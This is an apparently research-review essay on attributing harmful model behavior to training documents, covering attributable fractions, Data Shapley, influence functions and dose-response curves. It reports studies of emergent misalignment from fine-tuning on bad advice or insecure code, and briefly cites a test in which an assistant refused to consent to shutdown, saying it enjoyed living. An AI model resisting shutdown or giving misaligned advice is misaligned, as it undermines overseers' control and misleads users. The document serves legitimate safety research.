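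These curves also show an ambiguity in the "data attribution hypothesis" of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which assumes that the documents responsible for a behavior are few. The responsible documents could be those that are enough to produce the behavior or those whose deletion would prevent it, and one set can be small when the other is large. Under saturation, 75 abusive documents are enough to produce the full 40 percent, but a developer would have to delete at least 3,601 documents (the 100 abusive ones and 3,501 of the others) to lower the rate at all. Under the threshold, it takes at least 4,101 documents to produce the behavior, but deleting 50 abusive ones stops it.

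### Component causes

Epidemiologists have a standard explanation for fractions that add up to more than 100 percent. Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 that a disease results from a sufficient cause, a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce it. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a person with poor balance from an old head injury who slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The fracture would not have happened without both the injury and the ice, so it is fully attributable to each.

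They also give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of the cases and drinking for 67 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because many cases need both.

People sometimes draw false conclusions by assuming that such fractions must add up to no more than 100 percent. Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute from the 1970s, when government scientists estimated that occupational exposures cause up to 40 percent of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that much less than 40 percent was left. The estimate may have been too high, but adding up the other shares couldn't show that. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes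 a similar mistake about breast cancer, where people conclude that 75 percent of cases have no known cause because the major risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25 percent. For the same reason, a developer who traces 60 percent of a behavior to one dataset cannot assume that everything else accounts for at most 40 percent.

In the chatbot example, if the behavior needs a dose above 6,000, the abusive and dismissive documents are components of the same sufficient cause. If the behavior saturates at a dose of 1,500, the data contain many separate sufficient causes, such as any 75 abusive documents or any 1,500 dismissive ones. The model's architecture and the training method are also components of each of these causes, although a comparison that holds them constant doesn't measure their contribution.

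People who hold different factors constant can attribute the same effect to different causes. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one develop the trait and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and varies the feed, concludes that the diet is responsible. Developers could disagree in the same way under the threshold response. If all of one company's datasets include the dismissive documents, contempt will appear only when someone adds the abusive ones, and the company will attribute it to those. A company that starts with the abusive documents will attribute it to the dismissive ones. The attributable fraction for a set of documents therefore applies only to a particular dataset and can change when the other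 data change.

### Documents that contributed without making a difference

In the saturating case, both groups have an attributable fraction of zero even though they are the only sources of contempt. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes two kinds of cases that people may mean when they call a disease attributable to an exposure. An excess case would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped cause, whether or not the disease would have occurred anyway.

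In their starkest example, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, but without it the shell might have killed him, leaving the number of deaths by the end of the day unchanged.

Greenland and Robins show that the two counts can differ greatly. In one example, 24 people in a group exposed to radiation develop leukemia within 20 years, but only 18 would have without the exposure. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25 percent. If the radiation caused mutations in six people and left the others unharmed, it played a part in only those six cases. But it played a part in all 24 if it made each case develop five years early. Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities without knowing more about the biology.

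The attributable fraction for documents is an excess fraction, so it is zero when removing the documents would not have changed the behavior, even if they helped cause it. This makes it the right measure for deciding what to delete, but a poor one for finding out where a model learned to be contemptuous.

An average over many people can also hide how two causes work together. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people. The first falls ill if exposed to either of two causes, and the second only if exposed to both. Either cause alone makes one person ill and the two together make both people ill, so the effects seem to add when we count cases, even though they don't add for either person.

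The same could happen with the questions used to test a chatbot. Suppose it responds contemptuously to 40 of 100 questions. For 20 of these, either group of documents is enough to cause the contempt, and for the other 20 both are necessary. Removing either group leaves 20 contemptuous answers, and removing both leaves none. Each group therefore has an attributable fraction of 50 percent, just as it would if each had separately caused half of the contemptuous answers. A developer could distinguish the two cases by recording which questions still get contemptuous answers after each removal, since these would be the same 20 questions in the first case and different ones in the second.

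### Averaging over the order of removal

When causes overlap, one way to make the fractions add up is to remove the causes one after another and credit each only with the additional reduction. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced these sequential attributable fractions in 1995. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives their example of chronic cough, in which smoking had an attributable fraction of 41.2 percent, and smoking and dust at work together had 51.2 percent. Dust gets the remaining 10 percent if smoking is removed first, but it may get more if it is removed before smoking.

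Eide and Gefeller avoided choosing an order by averaging each cause's sequential fraction over every possible order. These averages, called average attributable fractions, add up to the combined fraction for all the causes. With more causes, the number of orders soon becomes too large to use them all, so Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) average over a random sample of orders in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*.

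The chatbot data have only two groups, so there are only two orders.

| Documents and response | Fraction if removed first | Fraction if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, linear | 28.6 percent | 28.6 percent | 28.6 percent |
| Dismissive, linear | 71.4 percent | 71.4 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Either group, saturates at 1,500 | 0 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| Either group, needs more than 6,000 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 50 percent |

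Each group gets 50 percent both when the groups are redundant and when both are necessary. If both are necessary, deleting the 100 abusive documents solves the problem, and the 5,000 dismissive documents can stay. If the groups are redundant, deleting the abusive documents accomplishes nothing unless the developer also deals with the dismissive ones. The separate fractions distinguish these cases, but averaging them loses that information, so it is better to report the behavior after removing each group alone and after removing both. Including the original model and a model trained without any bad data, this takes at most five sets of training runs.

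Averages are more useful for dividing up responsibility. The average attributable fraction applies the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) describes how Land and Gefeller applied it to heart attacks. Heart attacks would be 77 percent less common without smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol. Of those 77 percentage points, the Shapley value assigns 40.5 to LDL cholesterol, 21.1 to smoking, and 8.0 and 7.4 to the other two kinds of cholesterol.

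Kargin proposes reporting how much each factor's contribution varies with the order, as well as its average. In the chatbot example, the standard deviation is zero in the linear case and 50 percentage points under both redundancy and joint necessity. The developer could therefore tell when the contributions don't simply add, but not whether to expect redundancy or joint necessity.

### Data Shapley

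Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data, partly to work out how to pay people fairly for data about themselves. Their method, Data Shapley, starts with a score U(S) for a model trained on a set S. They used measures of performance such as accuracy, but U could equally be the rate of a harmful behavior. For n sources of data, the value of source i is

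**(1/n) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)**

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of sources in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages how much i adds to U across sets of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. The values of all the sources add up to the total change in U. Sources that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a source that never changes U gets zero.

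An exact calculation would require training a model on every possible subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou approximated it. They added sources in random orders, retrained as they went, and stopped each pass when further data hardly affected the score. They tested the method on small models, including one that predicted cancer from the records of 1,000 patients. Removing the patients with the highest values made the predictions worse, and removing those with the lowest values improved them, so the values can at least identify useful and harmful data.

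A simpler measure is the leave-one-out score, the change from deleting a single source from the full dataset. In the chatbot example, these scores fail under both nonlinear responses: every document scores zero, because deleting one lowers the dose by at most 20, from 7,000 to 6,980. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) criticizes leave-one-out scores more generally, along with the influence functions that approximate them, for ignoring how documents interact within smaller sets.

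Data Shapley does consider those sets, and it gives the documents sensible scores. Suppose someone adds the 5,100 bad documents in random order. If the behavior needs a dose above 6,000, the document that takes the dose past that point gets all the credit, and an abusive document is about 20 times as likely as a dismissive one to be that document. If the behavior saturates at 1,500, only documents added before the dose reaches 1,500 get credit, in proportion to their weight. Averaged over all orders, each document's share of the credit is about its weight divided by 7,000, as in the linear case. Under all three curves, the abusive documents together get about 29 percent of the credit and the dismissive ones about 71 percent.

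The split changed from 50/50 to 29/71 only because the calculation now treats documents, instead of groups, as the sources. The scores are also now almost identical for three situations in which deleting the abusive documents would lower the rate by about a quarter, leave it unchanged, or reduce it to zero. They correctly rank abusive documents as the first to delete, but they can't be used to predict how much the rate would fall.

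Even the ranking can be misleading. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example with three suppliers of data and a test that covers three subjects. In one situation, each supplier covers a different subject. In another, the first two suppliers have the same data on two of the subjects, and the third covers the remaining one. Every supplier gets a value of one third in both situations, but dropping the first supplier reduces performance by a third in the first situation and not at all in the second. They prove that, without assumptions about how data combine, no method that uses only the Shapley values can compare two datasets more reliably than guessing. They extend the result to leave-one-out scores.

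Data Shapley does provably select the best documents under a reasonable assumption, which is that performance depends only on a sum of the documents' individual weights and never falls as that sum rises. The chatbot example meets this condition when performance is measured as low contempt, so the ranking works there. Real documents may not meet it, especially if many are near copies of one another or are harmful only in combination.

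### Removing, replacing and down-weighting

Deleting documents removes bad examples, but it also makes the dataset smaller, shortens training unless the developer repeats other data, and removes any useful knowledge the documents contained. Each remaining document then makes up a larger share of the dataset. If a model's contempt depends on the proportion of bad documents rather than their number, adding harmless documents would reduce it without any deletions.

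Replacing the documents keeps the dataset the same size, but the result depends on what replaces them. In the linear example, replacing the 100 abusive documents with neutral ones lowers the rate to 28.6 percent, the same as deleting them. Replacing them with mildly dismissive ones lowers it to 29.1 percent. If the replacements are so patient with beginners that each has a weight of −10, the rate falls to 22.9 percent. The calculated fraction would then be 43 percent, but a third of the reduction comes from the new documents. An experiment that replaces bad documents with good ones therefore needs a comparison with neutral replacements to show how much harm the bad ones did.

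Down-weighting keeps a document in the data but reduces its effect on the model, for example by halving its contribution to the training objective. When Ghorbani and Zou adapted models to a new population, they deleted the data with negative values and weighted the rest by value. In the chatbot example, halving the dismissive documents' weights, rewriting them to be half as dismissive, and deleting half of them at random all reduce the dose by 2,500. Real models might still respond differently to each, since only rewriting changes what the documents teach and only deletion removes their useful content.

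The size of the change also matters. Under the saturating response, reducing the weights of all the bad documents by 10 or even 50 percent would have no effect, but reducing them by 90 percent would leave a dose of 700 and lower the rate to about 19 percent. Testing only a small change can therefore make the data look irrelevant even when a large enough change would lower the rate.

### One training run or the whole recipe

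Asking which documents caused a behavior can mean asking about the particular training run that produced a model, or about the recipe, meaning the data and training method. These questions can have different answers because runs of the same recipe differ by chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers often confuse the two questions. Documents that come later in training have more influence, so a method that reshuffles the data and retrains cannot give the same answer as one that keeps the actual order fixed.

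The attributable fraction defined above concerns the recipe, because it compares rates averaged over several runs. Ordinary Data Shapley also concerns the recipe. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) studies a single run. At each training step, its method estimates how much each document in the current batch raises or lowers the model's error on a chosen text, then adds up these estimates over the run. The method requires no retraining, and its fastest version adds almost no time to training. Using it on GPT-2, a small language model, the researchers found that general text contributed most early in training, while text related to the chosen text became more important later, a change that a method looking only at the finished model would miss.

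The two approaches can disagree completely when documents are redundant. Suppose that the chatbot's behavior saturates at a dose of 1,500 and that all the abusive documents come first. The chatbot reaches its maximum contempt after 75 of them. If it forgets nothing afterward, a step-by-step account of that run attributes all the contempt to the abusive documents. Yet a model retrained without them would be just as contemptuous, because the dismissive documents would have the same effect, so the retraining comparison attributes none of the contempt to the abusive documents.

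Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can save copies of a model during training and see when the behavior first appeared. This history may matter to a court deciding whether a model's owner should pay for using someone's writing, one of the applications that Wang, Mittal and colleagues have in mind. But a developer who wants the next chatbot to treat beginners better needs to know how it would behave if some documents were removed and it were trained only on the rest, and the last run's history can't show that.

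## How unequal is the influence of individual documents?

The chatbot example assumed that an abusive document pushes the model 20 times as hard as a dismissive one. Measuring that ratio directly in a real model would require retraining it once for every document, which would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

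### How an influence function works

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the average loss over its training documents, where a document's loss measures how badly the model predicts it. If one document z gets a little extra weight ε in that average, the parameters shift slightly to a new minimum. This changes some behavior f, such as the log-probability of a contemptuous reply.

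At the old minimum the average loss has zero slope in every direction. At the new one, its slope and the slope added by the extra weight on z must cancel. For a small shift Δ, the slope of the average loss is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list of how much that loss changes with each parameter. Solving for Δ and multiplying by ∇f, the gradient of the behavior, gives

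**change in f ≈ −ε ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

The influence of z on f is this expression without the ε. Adding another copy of z to a dataset of N documents corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The term −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian shrinks that movement where the other documents constrain the parameters tightly and enlarges it where they don't. Multiplying by ∇f then keeps only the part of the movement that affects the behavior. A document can have a large gradient and still have no influence on contempt if it moves the parameters in an unrelated direction.

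In a model with one parameter, we can compare the estimate with the true effect. Let the data be 100 numbers, and let the loss of each be half its squared distance from the parameter, so that training finds their average and H is 1. If one number is 10 above the average, the formula predicts that deleting it will lower the average by 0.1, and the true drop is 0.101. If 25 of them are 10 above the average, the formula predicts that deleting them all will lower it by 2.5, but the true drop is 3.3. Each deletion gives the remaining numbers more weight in the average, and the formula doesn't account for this.

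### EK-FAC and cheaper substitutes

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

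EK-FAC starts from a version of the Hessian that cannot have negative curvature and adds a small constant so that it can be inverted. It treats the network's layers as independent, which gives each layer its own, smaller matrix. It then builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters and would need a matrix of 256 trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only 32 million entries in total. EK-FAC then keeps the main directions from this approximation and measures the curvature along each one again, which corrects some of the error.

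Researchers also save time by multiplying ∇f by the inverse Hessian once, after which each document requires only its own gradient and a simple product. Even so, ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining the model, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore score a sample of the documents.

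The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which is not true of language models. Developers stop training early, and many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. In that case, influence functions approximate how the finished model would change if one document gained weight while the model stayed close to its present parameters and predictions, which is narrower than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this narrower quantity and found that it did about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not check it against retraining, and they expect it to miss large internal reorganizations that occur during training.

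The simplest substitute, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely the document's gradient and the behavior's gradient point in the same direction. For an activation probe, researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes responses with the behavior from responses without it, then score each document by how far it moves the activity in that direction, which requires no document gradients. A language model can also read and rate the documents, but it has no information about the model in training, so its ratings reflect only the documents' content.

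These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representation of the text, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately about which documents mattered. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task.

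### Influence over pretraining text

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study four pretrained models. They took a question and an answer, then estimated how much each of several million passages of pretraining text had raised or lowered the probability of the answer. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1 percent of passages had between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. The worst 1 percent of pages in the earlier example had a similar share when an abusive page was 100 to 1,000 times as strong as a dismissive one. The inequality in the real model is thus large, but half or more of the positive influence usually lies outside the top 1 percent. (The figures leave out passages with negative influence. Grosse and colleagues call the measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration.)

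Influence was very unequal even among the top 500 of the 5 million passages. For most questions, the scores of these passages followed a power law, in which extremely high values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For three questions, the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation, so a longer search could find passages with far more influence than any seen so far.

Yet no single passage had much effect. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by 2.7. For the eight questions that Grosse and colleagues plotted for their largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an 11 percent increase in probability. A few such increases could not explain answers as specific as the model's. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned them from the "collective contributions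 of many training examples".

A small percentage of the documents can therefore account for a large share of the influence and still be a large number of documents. One percent of Dolma 3, for example, is far more than anyone could read.

The most influential passages can also look harmless. In one test, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared some words with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing". None of these passages contains the kind of material that a filter for dangerous text is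 meant to remove.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the origins of induction heads, parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern. The influence scores again followed a power law, with the top 10 percent of samples supplying up to half of the total. The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive, and some looked like garbage. A quality filter would probably delete such text, even though it helped build a useful part of the model.

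### Facts and procedures

Influence may be spread across documents differently for knowledge than for other things a model learns. Ruis and colleagues scored the influence of 5 million documents on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

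The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions. At least one of the top 500 documents out of 5 million (0.01 percent) stated the answer for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The answers to many individual arithmetic steps appeared in other documents, but those had little influence.

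The influential documents for mathematics usually showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas for most pairs of factual questions, the documents' influence on one answer was unrelated to their influence on the other. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by combining procedures learned from many documents instead of looking up answers.

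In the larger model, the top documents had a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which appears to contradict this. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence across more documents, but they warn that the result could be noise. A document can also have a larger share of the total influence and still be weaker, as the mathematical documents were.

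Another possible explanation is that the models learned arithmetic from a few rare documents, and the sample of 5 million missed them all. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant.

A habit such as contempt for beginners resembles a procedure more than a fact, because a model can apply it to questions on any subject. If the comparison holds, we should expect such habits to come from a broad set of documents that each contribute a little. But this is only an analogy, because Ruis and colleagues did not study habits of this kind.

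These results bear on the data attribution hypothesis, which assumes that the responsible set of documents is small. The assumption looks reasonable for a fact that only a few documents state, but less so for a procedure. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped the assumption and tried to predict a model's performance on a piece of text from the density of training data around it. A model with 6.9 billion parameters was slightly better at predicting text that had closer neighbors in the pretraining data. The relationship reversed when they estimated density from a random sample of the data instead, so their method doesn't settle whether the nearest documents matter more than the many distant ones.

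### An experiment with bad advice

Estimates of influence are more convincing when someone retrains the model to check them. Paulo and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, using data in which every document was bad. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, and collected 10 answers to each. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and any answer below 3 counted as misaligned.

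To calculate the gradient of the behavior, they collected answers from a misaligned model and weighted each by how far its grade differed from the average for the same question. This separates what makes answers good or bad from what they all have in common, such as being in English. They then ranked the 5,900 examples by EK-FAC and retrained the model without the top or bottom fifth.

| Training data (career advice) | Misaligned answers |
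|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45 percent |
| Without a random 20 percent | about 45 percent |
| Without the most influential 20 percent | about 40 percent |
| Without the least influential 20 percent | almost 55 percent |
| Without the 20 percent that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| Without the 20 percent that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47 percent |

The bad examples did not contribute equally. Results differed by almost 15 percentage points between removing the fifth ranked most influential and removing the fifth ranked least influential. Repeating the remaining examples, so that the model trained for as many steps as before, made almost no difference.

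Fewer than 5 percent of the model's answers were misaligned before fine-tuning, so these figures imply that the most influential fifth of the examples accounts for 11 to 13 percent of the increase in misaligned answers. That is less than a fifth of the increase, even though these are supposed to be the worst documents. The random fifth accounts for approximately none of it. The least influential fifth has an attributable fraction of about −22 to −25 percent, because removing those examples makes misaligned answers more common.

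A plausible explanation is that the data are highly redundant and that weak examples dilute strong ones. Once the model has seen enough bad advice, the rate of harmful behavior seems to depend more on the examples' average strength than on their number. Deleting weak examples raises that average, while deleting strong ones lowers it.

Experiments that trained on only a small part of the data support this. A random 5 percent of the examples (295) produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. One selection of 5 percent led to a misalignment rate of 60 percent, and another to only 20 percent. A single pass over 1 percent of the examples had little effect, but it gave the model only about four updates, compared with 369 for the full dataset. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to equalize the number of updates, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the misalignment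 by itself, while the least influential 1 percent produced hardly any.

Fifty-nine well-chosen examples are nearly enough to cause the behavior, but deleting the 1,180 most influential examples reduces it by only 5 percentage points. The chatbot whose contempt levels off showed the same pattern.

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was informative in the middle. They divided the examples into ten groups in order of influence and trained a separate set of models on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. The rate generally rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step, and there was no obvious boundary where an extreme tail began.

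Part of this gradient reflects how well the models learned to give bad advice at all. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave misaligned answers to slightly under 80 percent of questions in the training subject, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset. Some of the low-influence examples may have been less effective at teaching the model to give bad advice.

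### What the influential examples look like

The most influential career advice was often absurd and delivered with complete confidence. For example, a mobile developer who wanted to move into scientific research was told to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist, and a customer service worker returning after three years away was told to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential advice was closer to unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience or suggesting visits to coffee shops in Amsterdam to meet people who work in technology.

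Paulo and colleagues tested whether examples could be sorted without gradients by having a language model rate each one for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence, so the ratings missed something that affects misalignment, which the researchers did not identify.

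WildGuard also did less well than influence scores on this dataset. The misalignment rate rose with WildGuard's harmfulness score across its ten groups, but usually less steeply than it did with influence scores. WildGuard had a harder task here than on the mixture of good and bad advice, because every example was bad. Simpler measures, such as an example's length or the model's loss on it, predicted almost nothing.

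The ranking depends on the model as well as the documents. Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples for models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations for car advice were only 0.3 to 0.6, and some for career and education advice were negative. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less than filtering with Olmo's own. Belonging to the same family didn't reliably help. A developer therefore can't assume that the worst documents for a small test model will be the worst for a larger one.

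This experiment found unequal influence among documents that were all chosen to be bad, so it doesn't show how a few openly abusive pages compare with millions of slightly dismissive ones in a mostly harmless corpus. Paulo and colleagues also trained small add-ons to the model instead of all its parameters, and calculated influence only for those add-ons.

### Adding up the influence of a group

Comparing a small group of extreme documents with a large group of mild ones requires an estimate of each group's influence. Standard influence functions estimate this by adding up the influence of each document in the group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that such a sum cannot reflect interactions between documents. For the chatbot whose contempt saturates, each document's influence and leave-one-out score are both zero. The sum for all 5,100 bad documents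 is therefore also zero, even though removing them all would end the contempt.

The sums can be more accurate than this for real groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them on five datasets, including one of spam emails and one of hospital records. They formed 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. They chose many groups with similar members because those seemed most likely to make the method fail. They then retrained without each group and compared the actual change with the prediction.

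The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted effects were often far from the actual size. Influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, as they did for the 25 numbers above. They can therefore show which group matters more without accurately estimating how much of the behavior would disappear without it. Koh and colleagues also proved that the close agreement is not guaranteed in general. The formula was designed for models with a single best set of parameters, which includes the simple classifiers they tested but not language models.

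In two of their case studies, a group's influence depended on its size in one but not in the other. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, automatic rules had labeled the examples, and a rule's influence depended on how many examples it had labeled but not on how accurate it was. This resembles Rose's arithmetic, in which a large group matters because it is large. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, a worker's influence had no correlation with the number of pairs they wrote, and differences between the pairs mattered more than how many there were.

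### Whether high scores go to the right documents

Researchers can check whether the top-ranked documents are the right ones only if they know the source of a behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created such cases by training one model on data that included sentences with a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and another on the same data with all such sentences they could find removed. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers could then count how many of the 10 highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

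On average, influence functions favored the removed sentences, but their success varied widely. For the pattern that distinguishes "there are few cars" from "there are all cars", up to 86 percent of the top 10 sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", only 30 percent did, although a simple search for shared words found the removed sentences perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods compared.

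A low percentage isn't always a failure, because sentences without the grammatical pattern may also have helped the model learn it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but does show that a pronoun should match its noun. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) tested such indirect evidence by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside every sentence that their rules identified as containing the pattern. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5 percent, from the rest of a corpus of 2.4 million. As a control, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

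Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than the control did for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern reduced accuracy less than deleting 60,000 influential sentences that didn't.

This is the clearest evidence here that a small percentage of documents can have a large effect on a behavior they don't resemble. But 60,000 sentences are still a lot, the models were tiny by current standards (67 million parameters), and the study tested grammar rather than harmful behavior. Dai and colleagues also found that the largest effects were mostly on patterns the models had not learned well in the first place.

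### Reinforcement learning

The scores are less trustworthy when a model learns from its own responses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning taught the model the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving that answer a bonus. The bonus applied only to some responses during the first 200 of 1,000 steps, so the scores could be checked against a known, concentrated set of documents.

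In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining reduced the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random responses changed nothing. The rewarded responses were therefore a real cause of the behavior, but influence scores couldn't reliably find them. The scores identified rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behavior, worked about as well and beat the best influence method in two of the three runs.

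The reason is that the model is trained by comparing several responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all the responses earn the same reward, it learns nothing from that prompt. The planted bonus created differences in reward, which produced larger updates, so the scores mostly identified the steps in which the model was learning at all. Among the early steps with any learning, every method did about as well as chance.

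Nautiyal then scored individual responses and corrected for their fluency, since fluency alone predicted which ones contained the planted word. The influence scores achieved 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model without training it further, its result fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

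## How does harmful behavior grow with the amount of bad data?

A developer can rank documents by influence to decide which to delete first, but the ranking doesn't show how much the model's behavior will change. That depends on the dose-response curve, which gives the rate of a behavior for each amount or share of bad data. To measure this curve, experimenters train models on mixtures with progressively more bad documents, then test every model the same way.

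The curve helps decide between the two explanations because it shows how little bad data is enough to cause harmful behavior. If contempt appears only once half of the documents are bad, a 1 percent tail of extreme documents cannot have caused it, unless those documents are much stronger than the ones in the experiment. A tail could be responsible on its own if a few hundred documents among millions are enough.

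### What a filter does under four curves

Suppose that 30 percent of a fine-tuning dataset is bad and that a filter finds a third of the bad documents. Deleting them leaves 20 bad documents for every 70 good ones, so the bad share falls to 22 percent.

If 30 percent of the training documents are bad, a filter that removes a third of them lowers the share to about 22 percent. If harmful behavior rises in proportion to the share of bad documents, it becomes about a quarter less common. If the behavior appears only above a share of 25 percent, the filter eliminates it. If the behavior already reaches its maximum rate at 5 percent, the filter changes nothing, and it would have to remove about 88 percent of the bad documents before the rate began to fall.

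Harmful behavior can also rise and then fall as the share of bad data grows. If it peaks at 20 percent, deleting bad documents from a dataset with a higher share moves it toward the peak and can make the model behave worse. Mixing in good documents could do the same.

### Insecure code and wrong advice

Wang and colleagues measured how emergent misalignment grows with the share of bad data by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varying how many were bad. Insecure code caused mild misalignment when it made up 75 percent of the examples. For subtly wrong health advice, 25 percent was enough. At 5 percent, neither kind of data produced any misaligned answers, so misalignment seems to appear only above a threshold, which differs by the kind of data.

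The models had already changed internally by then. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. Fine-tuning made the feature substantially more active even when only 5 percent of the examples were bad. The threshold may therefore result from how the test measures misalignment. Each bad example may shift the model a little, but its answers may not become bad enough for the grader to count until the shift is large.

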